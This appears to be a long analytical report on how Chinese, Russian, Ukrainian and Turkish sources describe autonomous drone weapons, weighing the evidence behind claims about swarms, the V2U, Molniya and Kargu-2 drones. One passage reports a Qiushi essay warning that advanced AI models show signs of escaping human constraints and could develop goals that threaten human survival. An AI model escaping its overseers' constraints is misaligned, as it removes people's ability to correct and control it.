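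Even if every word of the broadcast is true, it is unclear what "control" means. Suppose 50 of the 200 drones are there to attack, and the operator must approve each target and takes ten seconds each time. The last drone would wait more than eight minutes for permission, though the swarm is supposed to speed up the battle. The operator would probably approve targets in groups, or set an area and let the software choose. A spokesman could call any of these human control, but in the last case the drones would be autonomous weapons.

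*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a 2026 state television video in which CETC presented a swarm of 96 drones under one operator. The company's engineers said that with no signal at all the drones could still complete their mission together, and that they could "operate entirely on their own without human controls". Read literally, this contradicts Jiang's statement that weapons must stay under human control. But the engineers may have meant only that the drones could keep flying and coordinating after losing contact, and the quotation is a translation, so its wording about autonomy needs particular care.

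Hosford, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, finds the claim somewhat more credible because civilian Chinese firms advertise similar technology. One small company offers a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a cheap attack quadcopter. Such advertisements show that several firms are working on the same problem. But the sellers are probably hoping for PLA contracts, so their advertisements add little evidence that CETC's swarm can do what its engineers said.

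### What the specialists write for one another

Chinese specialists have described much less impressive armed forces in their own journals. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, Bresnick (2024) searched China's main database of academic journals, found 130 relevant articles published from 2020 to 2022, and read them all. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using military AI, and logged the concerns and recommendations in each. Affiliates of the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had authors with other employers or no known affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

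Many of these writers thought AI could let China catch up with the United States, but they feared that the PLA was still behind. Their doubts covered most of what a military AI system needs:

- **Data.** The PLA had trouble collecting, managing and analysing military data.
- **Sensors.** China needed better high-end sensors to supply that data.
- **Networks.** Communications might fail in an intense war, and enemies might break into the networks.
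- **Testing.** Military standards and methods of evaluation were not rigorous enough.

Some of the doubts concerned AI itself. Many authors in China's defence journals warned that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, hit friendly troops, or start or escalate a war. Their warnings complicate a common Western view of the PLA. After the 2025 parade, an analyst told the BBC that China was very comfortable with putting AI into the sequence of decisions that leads to a strike (BBC's *What new weapons on show at huge parade say about China's military*). That may be true of its commanders, but it was not true of many of these authors.

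The authors were writing in Chinese for other experts, so they had less reason than a spokesman to mislead foreigners. Bresnick thinks deliberate misrepresentation is unlikely. But he admits that even PLA researchers may not know about the most secret programmes, or may not be free to discuss them, and that censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. He also doesn't claim that the authors influence policy.

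One of Bresnick's choices could make the PLA look weaker than its own experts thought it was. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, he treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. That is sensible, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may only mean that every army needs them. Engineers and academics can also gain research money by describing a gap, as American contractors can. And because he selected the 59 articles for their discussion of obstacles, they show what worried Chinese experts but not how worried the profession was overall.

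The articles also stop at the end of 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Chinese AI models have since moved closer to American ones, so a Chinese author would now have less reason to fear that China is far behind in models. The PLA's purchase requests in 2023 and 2024 included tools for many of the problems the journals had described, such as finding submarines and seeing through camouflage. The swarm test under jamming addressed the worry about communications, if CCTV described it accurately.

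Doubts about testing are less outdated. The November 2026 CSIS study of the PLA warned that corruption could lead to falsified evaluation reports, and neither CCTV nor the university has released a record that would let outsiders judge the swarm's reliability. The data problem also persisted in 2023, when writers in the PLA's own newspaper were still discussing it.

### Being behind as a reason to hurry

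The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping phases: mechanisation, the adoption of information technology, and preparation for "intelligentized warfare", in which militaries use AI throughout their weapons, command and intelligence. It has published no official guidance on how to fight such a war, and Bresnick considers its definitions deliberately vague.

Chinese strategists use the American lead as an argument for moving faster. Liu Guozhi, a general who formerly worked for the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on a bend in the road. On this view, a new technology reduces the value of what the leader has already built, so the army that is behind has the most to gain from adopting it early. American officials who say that China is catching up also conclude that their own military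 should move faster.

The argument assumes that AI will change war enough to matter. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, the Japanese army colonel Takagi (2025) asked whether the PLA had good reason to think so. He read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, and found that 132 discussed military AI. Of these, 40 dealt with commanders' decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and 10 with understanding the battlefield.

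The writers knew the technology's weaknesses. They warned that unmanned weapons could get out of control or strike first by accident, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders could decide. They pointed out that armies collect huge amounts of unlabelled data, some of it planted by the enemy, and that a chatbot asked about military matters missing from its training data would answer more or less at random.

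They were still willing to bet on AI. One argument was that larger models might develop abilities that smaller ones lack, as ChatGPT seemed to have done. Another was that new technology can make old problems disappear, as when cars replaced the 300,000 horses whose manure London had struggled with. Some writers cited AI's high scores in American law and biology exams as a sign that it could surpass most commanders. Some reasoned from AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, that AI could learn about future wars without human experience.

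These last two arguments are weak, because an exam has known answers and no enemy, and both players of a board game can see the whole board. But the writers were right not to judge AI by the models of 2023, which later ones have far surpassed.

Takagi's main objection is about war more than AI. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others argued that bombers could win a war alone by terrorising civilians until they gave up. Takagi writes that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. He concludes that the PLA understands AI's dangers and limits, and knows that its reforms may rest on an overestimate. The accusation in the title therefore applies more to what the theorists hope for than to what they know. His sources are newspaper essays on theory, which may reflect what the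 PLA encourages officers to imagine more than what its commanders plan to do.

### Strength on show, restraint in words

The evidence only partly supports the idea that China boasts at home and pleads weakness abroad. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un attended the parade, and Peng wrote about it in English for foreign readers. The admissions of weakness appeared mostly in Chinese journals. Beijing's spokespeople tell foreign governments that China is restrained, which does not imply that it is weak.

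The two messages can work together. By displaying drones, China warns Taiwan and the United States that a war would bring heavy losses, and by promising restraint, it tells other countries that they have no need to join an alliance against it. The parade also appeals to national pride and helps arms makers advertise. Specialists can cite an American lead to support requests for research money, and the same lead supports Jiang's complaint that Washington wants to use its advantage in AI for "absolute military dominance".

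Some of the foreign alarm that Zhang calls hype starts with how Chinese officials and companies describe their own weapons. Aita relied on a Chinese general's press conference when he urged his readers to take the new drones seriously, and Hosford quoted CETC's engineers to American readers. If Chinese spokespeople promise human control while engineers on television advertise weapons that work without it, foreign governments may stop believing the promise, even if it is sincere.

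On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal and one of its most authoritative publications, carried an essay on the global governance of AI under the byline Qingyuan. The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Its tone was more anxious than Beijing's had been some weeks earlier, when Beijing dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and treated calls to slow its development as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

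The essay's military passage says that armies are deploying autonomous unmanned weapons faster, that AI in command systems leaves less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. It does not name the armies, but the PLA is plainly one of them. It blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs that it says have damaged trust and made it difficult to cooperate on limiting military AI. In a Chinese official text of 2026, "certain countries" chiefly means the United States.

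According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the danger to human existence in so authoritative an outlet. The same post says some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. It also says the essay does not ask anyone to slow down.

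The warning helps Beijing's case for global rules centred on the United Nations, and the essay gives no example of a model escaping its constraints. But the claim fits poorly with Beijing's recent talk of fearmongering and with the PLA's own plans, so it is more believable than a complaint about American hegemony. The essay's proposals are much more cautious than its warning. It recommends that countries hold a long-term dialogue on limiting autonomous weapons but first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate forecasting, public health and disaster relief.

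## How does Russia describe its own autonomous weapons and its opponents'?

Russian officials and companies have heavily promoted combat robots that failed or were never proven effective. They have published far less about the cheap drones whose software now worries Ukraine, so most of what outsiders know about those drones comes from Ukrainians who have taken them apart. These Ukrainians know the hardware well, but they may also have a reason to exaggerate the threat, because they want weapons and money from their allies.

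### Putin's remark of 2017

On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told students in a televised lesson for the start of the school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (translation quoted in Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). This is the most quoted Russian statement about AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an American article, credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

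According to GantNews, Putin also said that nobody should gain a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia took the lead it would share the technology as it shares its nuclear technology. In that context, his sentence sounds less like a threat than it does on its own. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), a transcript of his opening remarks, contains career advice and nothing about AI. He described no weapon and promised no money, so the remark does not reach even stage one, a plan.

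Russia's official plan is more modest. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It notes that the national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as their competitor in the most advanced research. Russian developers instead adapt free Western and Chinese models to practical tasks. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes Russia as behind in the most powerful models but a leader in some narrow military uses. Taking Putin's sentence as evidence of strength therefore overrates Russia, but its drones are better than its weak chatbots would suggest.

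### Robots on the parade ground and in Syria

The Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and missiles. A person drives it by radio, so it is not an autonomous weapon, although its designers hoped to make it more autonomous. They intended it to work up to three kilometres from its operator. Russia sent it to Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, reported on its performance there at a conference in St Petersburg.

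Among low-rise buildings in Syria, operators could control Russia's unmanned mini-tank at only 300 to 500 metres, between a tenth and a sixth of the planned distance. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*, the cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure, and it could fire only when the vehicle stood still. The sensors could not identify targets beyond two kilometres, and one optical station often raised false alarms.

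In *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018), Samuel Bendett, an American analyst who reads Russian sources, noted that a publicity film of the Uran-9 had shown signs of the vehicle's limits. On the test range, it fired its machine guns while moving but its cannon only when stationary. The range was also an open field with a few obstacles, quite unlike a Syrian town. Bendett thought many observers had assumed that the vehicle would perform as advertised, and added that American contractors also promote weapons before there is proof that they work.

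In January 2019 the head of the arms maker Kalashnikov told state media that the army had adopted the Uran-9, according to Task & Purpose. Engineers may have fixed some of the faults by then, but the announcement included no new test results.

Critics of the robot made mistakes too. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) put the control range at about 33 to 54 metres, roughly a tenth of the figure Anisimov gave, and referred to high-rise buildings where he had said low-rise. Anisimov was probably too pessimistic. According to Bendett, he expected that unmanned systems would not be able to take part effectively in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He may still be proved right about armed ground robots, but flying drones dominated the war in Ukraine well before then.

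The Marker is a ground robot developed for a Russian state research fund. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, said it would use a library of target images to recognise and attack American Abrams and German Leopard tanks automatically. Ukraine had not yet received either type of tank. Rogozin soon announced that four Markers had reached occupied eastern Ukraine, but nobody appears to have published a test record or film of one destroying a tank.

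In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a combat aircraft that it said would command a swarm of up to ten small drones. In 2023 it turned to another manufacturer for swarm software, and at a 2024 arms fair it showed only a revised airframe. Bondar found no public evidence that the swarm had ever flown in combat, and the Ukrainian soldiers she consulted had not encountered it. Because Russia readily sends unfinished weapons to the front, she took the swarm's absence as a sign that it was still a concept. By August 2025 industry observers expected Kronshtadt to go bankrupt.

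### The Lancet

The Lancet is a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to Kalashnikov. Normally a reconnaissance drone finds a target, people at a ground station select it, and the Lancet receives the target's position and picture. ZALA has said that improved software recognises targets better and guides the final dive, and that Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack thought the Lancet's manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

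A Lancet operator gave better evidence for some autonomy when he told an interviewer that during the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, the image-recognition software on ZALA's civilian drones, which spots fires and faults on power lines. So software probably steers some Lancets for the last seconds, but the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* mentions reported glitches in the automatic lock-on. A person still picks the target, so this doesn't make the Lancet an autonomous weapon.

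### The V2U

The V2U is a small loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, first spotted it at a Russian public event in September 2024 and published a description of it in June 2025. In *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Long War Journal called it a significant step for Russia "if these reports are true", and could not establish who made it.

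When the HUR took the drone apart, it found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a cheap American processor module that can run image-recognition software. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the HUR also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. A pilot might have been able to use the modem to send the drone commands or watch its video, so the hardware was consistent with both autonomous flight and human control.

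The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, so an operator could not have chosen their targets in flight. Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and the change in hardware is the best evidence for her conclusion.

The evidence for her most striking example is weaker. She writes that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route when they detected a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But versions recovered that June and July still had modems, so somebody may have directed the May attack over the mobile network. She also suggests that the drones recognise one another by marks painted on their wings, which would let them fly as a swarm without radio, but says she inferred this from pictures.

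### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood aircraft that Russian volunteers first built in garages. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian officials and experts said that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and that it chose its exact target by itself once it was near, most likely propane tanks.

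The strongest evidence that the drones were autonomous is their code, which officials said listed the kinds of object the drones had learned to recognise and attack. The drones also had no antennas and sent no radio signals, which makes a live pilot very unlikely. Their computers held pictures of the terrain, but these show only that the drones could navigate by camera. American Tomahawk missiles navigated by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s, as the Ukrainian Molfar Intelligence Institute notes in a November 2026 study of Russian long-range weapons.

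Investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it. Some experts had doubted that anyone would ever get such proof. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, pointed Breaking Defense to an outside analysis of another Russian drone's AI. He thought it looked about right, but wrote of an independent confirmation, "I don't think one can even exist."

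The confirmation for Zaporizhzhia is still incomplete. Ukrainian officials showed The New York Times two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its module. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Outside engineers would also need the code, and Ukraine has a reason to withhold it, because publishing it would reveal to Russia exactly what Ukraine had learned.

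Later accounts claimed more than the evidence supports. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall on the way. The three may have died because the software could not steer past an obstacle, which is a reason to fear such weapons, but a different one from a machine choosing its victims.

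Only some Molniya drones are autonomous, though readers could also conclude that all of them are. On the standard version, an operator picks a target and the software keeps tracking it if the radio link fails. By Bondar's figures, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone, months before May 2026, when Ukraine says tests of autonomous versions began in Zaporizhzhia.

### Ukraine's own drones

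Ukraine uses similar software. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described Ukraine's drones as partly autonomous, with people still deciding on attacks, and full autonomy as an aspiration. But by the summer of 2026, Ukraine was testing drones that choose their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister.

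Ukrainian manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says his country crossed that line much earlier. He told New Scientist that in 2024 his side sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they found. Pilots who later inspected the area by drone counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualified the claim with "if true". Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and no published film or log supports his account. But he was admitting to something many governments want to ban, and few people would invent such an admission.

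Promotional claims are also common. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make AI drones that dozens of Ukrainian units use, said that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he gave no measure of effectiveness.

| Claim | Highest stage the public evidence supports | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The Uran-9 is ready for the army | 4, and the test went badly | A later test showing that the faults are gone |
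| The Marker finds and attacks tanks by itself | 3 | A test record or a confirmed strike |
| Kronshtadt's aircraft commands a swarm | 3 | Any film of the swarm flying |
| Software guides the Lancet's final dive | 6, plus one operator's testimony about the software | Logs from a recovered drone |
| The V2U picks its own targets | 6, and probably 7 for versions without a modem | The recovered software, open to outside engineers |
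| A Molniya picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia | 7, on Ukrainian officials' account of the code | The code and pictures of that drone's wreck |
| Ukrainian drones killed soldiers autonomously in 2024 | 7, on the word of one manufacturer | Film, logs or a second witness |

### Why Ukraine warns and Russia belittles

Ukraine can use Russia's autonomous drones as an argument for more aid, since jamming does not work against a drone with no radio link and other defenses cost money. A drone expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* said Ukraine "must not let the Russians lead this race". Such warnings also help Ukraine make the case for its own autonomous weapons, which are easier to justify if the enemy already has them.

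Reports of foreign parts in Russian drones strengthen the case for export controls, and which country gets the blame can depend on which parts are counted. The HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, stressed that most of the V2U drone's parts were foreign and chiefly Chinese, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Bondar counted only components that support AI, using 705 from various Russian unmanned systems, and found that American companies supplied 57 percent of the processors and Chinese companies less than 9 percent of the total. Both findings can be right, because a drone's motors and batteries may come from China while its processor carries an American brand.

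Ukrainian officials have sometimes denied alarming claims about Russian weapons, including some about upgrades to Shahed drones. Defence Blog's *Ukraine denies Shahed drone upgrade claims* reported that experts had no verified evidence of AI-enabled autonomy in the drones. In June 2025, however, the HUR announced that it had found AI in one new version. These statements may concern different models, and Ukraine's government also has reason to calm people whose cities come under Shahed attack.

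Russia gains from making Ukrainian and Western weapons look weak. Western voters may stop paying for weapons they think are useless, and Russian soldiers may fight more confidently against them. When Germany and the United States promised tanks in January 2023, Putin's spokesman said they would burn like all the rest. Many of them did burn, as did a great many Russian tanks.

In September 2026 the state broadcaster RT reported that Ukraine had admitted Russian drones were superior. RT was citing Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, who had told Ukrainian media that Russia was ahead in running AI on board drones. He described software that could recognise a tank, a locomotive or a soldier holding a weapon, and said Ukraine did not yet use such technology widely. RT's experts added that Russia had been doing this for a long time. RT's report is not a second source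 for Russia's lead, because it repeats Beskrestnov's claim.

His evidence was also uneven. He had seen the names of target types in files from downed drones, which is strong evidence, though he said most of the data was encrypted. The V2U's storage had risen from 128 gigabytes to as much as four terabytes, and he inferred from this that Russia's AI models were growing. That inference is doubtful, because he said the drones ran YOLOv5, an older free program for recognising objects, and even its largest standard version needs only a few hundred megabytes. Pictures of terrain for navigation would fill the space much faster.

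### American fears in Russian news

A few days earlier, the state news agency RIA Novosti had used an opponent's warning in much the same way. It reported remarks on AI by the Pentagon official Emil Michael under a headline about China overtaking the United States, and linked to a story about a Chinese city that had become a centre for AI computing. The article does not mention Russia's own position in AI, which would compare poorly with either country's.

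Such coverage lets the Kremlin present American power as fading without having to show that Russia's is growing. It also flatters China, a partner Russia needs. Russia's position at the UN talks on autonomous weapons led it to block a new mandate in November 2026. Nadibaidze, who analysed its statements there from 2014 to 2022, attributed that position largely to Russia's wish to be recognised as a great power in a world with several centres of power. Stories in which Washington fears Beijing fit that view of the world. They may also be accurate, since American officials do fear losing their lead, and selected true stories are harder to rebut than false ones.

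### Overrating Russia's army, then underrating it

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western analysts thought Russia's army was far stronger than it proved to be. American officials reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within days, but Russian troops left the region around the capital within six weeks. Analysts were wrong partly because they trusted Russia's account of its own modernisation. The defence ministry had said that about 70 percent of its forces' equipment was modern. Even if accurate, that figure counted deliveries and was little help in judging whether crews could use the equipment, whether it had spare parts or whether commanders could coordinate it.

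Analysts also had evidence of real Russian successes. Bendett noted in 2018 that Russian drones in Syria had flown more hours than crewed aircraft on reconnaissance missions. Yet Bondar found that Russia entered Ukraine in 2022 with unreliable drone supplies and no structured training for operators. Syria, a small expedition against enemies with few air defences, had been a poor guide to a large war. Most of the analysts were probably sincere, and overestimating Russia did not obviously help those who wanted to arm Ukraine, because a government that expected Kyiv to fall in days had little reason to send it heavy weapons.

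Some Western leaders then began to play down Russia's ability to make weapons. In September 2022 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the Russian military was taking chips from dishwashers and refrigerators to repair its equipment. But Russia could still build advanced weapons. Less than three years later, Ukrainians were finding Nvidia modules in Russian V2U drones, and Russia was already turning the Molniya drone from a garage project into a mass-produced weapon. The Molniya first cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet drone. The defence ministry also copied the volunteers' drone schools, and in August 2024 it founded Rubicon, a centre whose instructors fight at the front and train other units there.

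Bondar attributes this progress to jamming and heavy losses, which forced Russian engineers to find cheap solutions regardless of what officials were claiming. She also found that some contract soldiers reached the front after only three weeks of training, so an analyst who judged the whole army by its best drones might overrate it again.

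## How was Turkey's Kargu-2 drone described, and by whom?

The most widely repeated claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns a Turkish drone in Libya in 2020. It began with a few sentences in a 548-page report by UN investigators. Within three months, some news outlets had recast those sentences as a report of the first killing by a robot acting on its own. The drone's maker, which had advertised an autonomous mode, then denied that the drone had attacked autonomously.

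### What STM advertised

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. Its maker, STM, is a state-owned Turkish company, according to Al-Monitor, and the Turkish armed forces have reportedly had the drone since 2018. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the Kargu-2 as an anti-personnel weapon that can select and attack human targets, unlike the Harpy, which targets radars.

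STM offered the Kargu-2 with a manual and an autonomous mode. In the spring of 2021, reporters found that STM's publicity advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for attacking still or moving vehicles and people. iAfrikan's *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021) quoted another listed feature, an "autonomous and precise hit with minimal collateral damage". STM also said that 20 of the drones could work together as a swarm, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*.

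This was product publicity, so it reaches stage three on the scale of evidence, a prototype on display. The promise of minimal collateral damage goes beyond that, because it implies that the software rarely picks the wrong target. A buyer would need test records, which are stage four evidence, to check this.

### What the UN panel wrote

A panel of independent experts investigated breaches of the UN Security Council's ban on arms transfers to Libya. In 2020 Turkey was supporting the internationally recognised government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar, a commander whose backers included Russia and the United Arab Emirates. In its report of 8 March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that the Tripoli government had announced on 27 March 2020.

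The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops during the offensive. It counted the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions among the autonomous systems. It wrote that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

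According to the passage, the Kargu-2 was in Libya, weapons of its kind chased Haftar's forces, and such weapons had been programmed to attack without a radio link. The passage doesn't describe any specific attack by a Kargu-2. Its use of "or" leaves unclear whether a remotely piloted drone, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, or a loitering munition attacked a given convoy.

The sentence about programming also leaves open whether the drones attacked without an operator's control. A weapon that does not require a link to its operator may still have one, and the operator may have used it. "Find" suggests that the drones searched for their own targets, but "capability" suggests a feature that they had, whether or not anyone used it. The panel does not identify its source for this feature in the passage. The source could have been an operator, a captured drone or STM's publicity.

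The sentence may not be mainly about the Kargu-2. The panel called loitering munitions in general "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and its list of weapons that had reached the Tripoli side also included a Harpy. The Harpy fits "fire, forget and find" well because it needs no operator. The panel credited the drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which use radar that a Harpy can home in on. But it added that the Pantsirs suffered even when their crews relied on cameras, which a Harpy could not have homed in on.

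The panel also did not report that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. Much of the later coverage relied on its phrase "significant casualties", but in the report that phrase follows a sentence about the Pantsirs, and the Pantsirs "suffered significant casualties". Those vehicles have crews, so people may well have died in them, but the panel did not say how many, if any, or whether a piloted drone or a loitering munition had hit the vehicles.

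### What evidence the report offers

The panel referred readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic, for details of the Kargu-2. The annexes hold the evidence for breaches of the arms embargo. The panel's table of breaches lists Turkey as responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya and gives 27 May 2020 as the date of identification, two months after the offensive began. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* also mentioned remnants of a Kargu-2 found in the country. All this is evidence that the drone was in Libya, but a picture of wreckage could not show which mode the operator had chosen.

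Trimble, in *UN*, an article for the trade magazine Aviation Week, wrote that a footnote attributed the claim about autonomy to a single confidential source. The report has such a footnote, but it follows the next sentence, which is about a Turkish system that jammed Haftar's drones. The panel's table also gives confidential sources for the jamming system, so the footnote probably belongs to that sentence, which would leave the sentence about autonomy with no source of its own. If Trimble was right that the footnote covers both sentences, the claim about autonomy has one source, whom nobody outside the panel can question.

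A French sceptic made a broader objection in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The panel had worked mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media, and without radio intercepts it could hardly have known that the drones had no link to an operator. The objection is strong against testimony from Haftar's side, because soldiers under attack cannot see whether a drone has a pilot, but weaker if the panel spoke to someone who had prepared the drones for launch.

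### From a paragraph to a headline

The press overlooked the passage for more than two months, until Zachary Kallenborn, who studied drones and terrorism at the University of Maryland, wrote about it in May. His article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021), answered "Quite possibly", and its introduction said that the Kargu-2 "may have been used" against retreating soldiers. New Scientist reported the story the same month.

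On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened, despite the "may" in its headline, by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. Both parts of that statement have some support, since STM advertised the ability and the panel reported the attacks, but together they suggest that the drone used the ability in the attack. Axios later wrote "if confirmed" and said it was unclear whether anyone had died.

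The next day, the American opinion site PJ Media ran *Meet the Future* (2021) with the headline "Drone Hunts Down a Human Without Being Ordered To". The headline dropped the "may" and reduced the convoys and retreating troops to one person. The American anti-drone campaigners Upstate Drone Action posted a similar story on their site, *A Rogue Killer Drone ‘Hunted Down’ a Human Target*, which relayed a British tabloid's account of a single soldier attacked while trying to retreat. "Rogue" and "without being ordered to" contradict the panel, which said that somebody had programmed the weapons to attack.

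The same story quoted the New York Post as saying that the drone was in a "highly effective" autonomous mode. The UN report used that phrase to describe the combined effect of piloted drones and autonomous weapons against the Pantsirs. The New York Post applied it to the Kargu-2's software, a judgment the panel never made.

By the end of May, the defence site Military Africa (2021) had written that the drone "hunted down" and "killed a human target" without instructions. The article omitted the panel's uncertainty and reported a death that the panel had not.

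Other outlets were more careful in their text than in their headlines. Trimble wrote that a drone in fully autonomous mode "may have attacked" retreating forces, but his headline said that Turkish drones had attacked them "In Autonomous Mode". DroneDJ's *Autonomous 'killer drone' hunted down human targets*, which credited Aviation Week and New Scientist, also left out the "may". An NPR story of 1 June noted that the UN report did not explicitly say that anyone had been killed. WRVO, one of the stations that carried the story, ran it under the headline *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*.

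Some reporting was more careful. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) kept the "may" and said that the UN report did not mention casualties from the drone attack. The UN declined the newspaper's request for comment, and STM did not reply. On 3 June, The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* warned that the UN had not said for certain that drones had attacked people autonomously, but it applied the report's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces instead of the Pantsirs. George Mason University's press office made a similar mistake in *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), which said that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties.

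The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) opens with the words "Tripoli, March 27, 2020" and calls the operation the first known case of killer robots sent out to track, target and kill people. The prime minister announced the offensive on that day, but the panel gave no date for any attack by a Kargu-2.

### Kallenborn and the sceptics

Kallenborn was more cautious than many of the articles that quoted him. He told The New York Times that the drone had clearly been used in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether it had been allowed to select its own target or had harmed anyone while doing so. In his view, the report "heavily implies, but does not state" that it had. The panel did imply this by calling the weapons autonomous and mentioning their programming in a passage about attacks on fleeing troops. But part of the case that the drone killed people seems to come from misreading the phrase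 about casualties.

He thought the incident important because the Kargu-2 appeared to recognise targets with machine learning. A Harpy, which targets radars, is unlikely to mistake a child for one, but software that sorts people by appearance could mistake a farmer holding a rake for a soldier with a gun. Nobody knew how often this would happen in a war.

Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the fighting had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. His remarks appear in the article from The Verge, reprinted for law students in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel's own account supports McDonald, since it credits the Tripoli government's success to a package of Turkish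 equipment that included frigates, air defences, artillery, surveillance drones and jammers.

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the story was news. She told The New York Times that armies had used loitering munitions in several earlier conflicts and that several makers already claimed theirs could act autonomously. She is right about the history, though a weapon that picks out people would still be a significant change from one that picks out radars.

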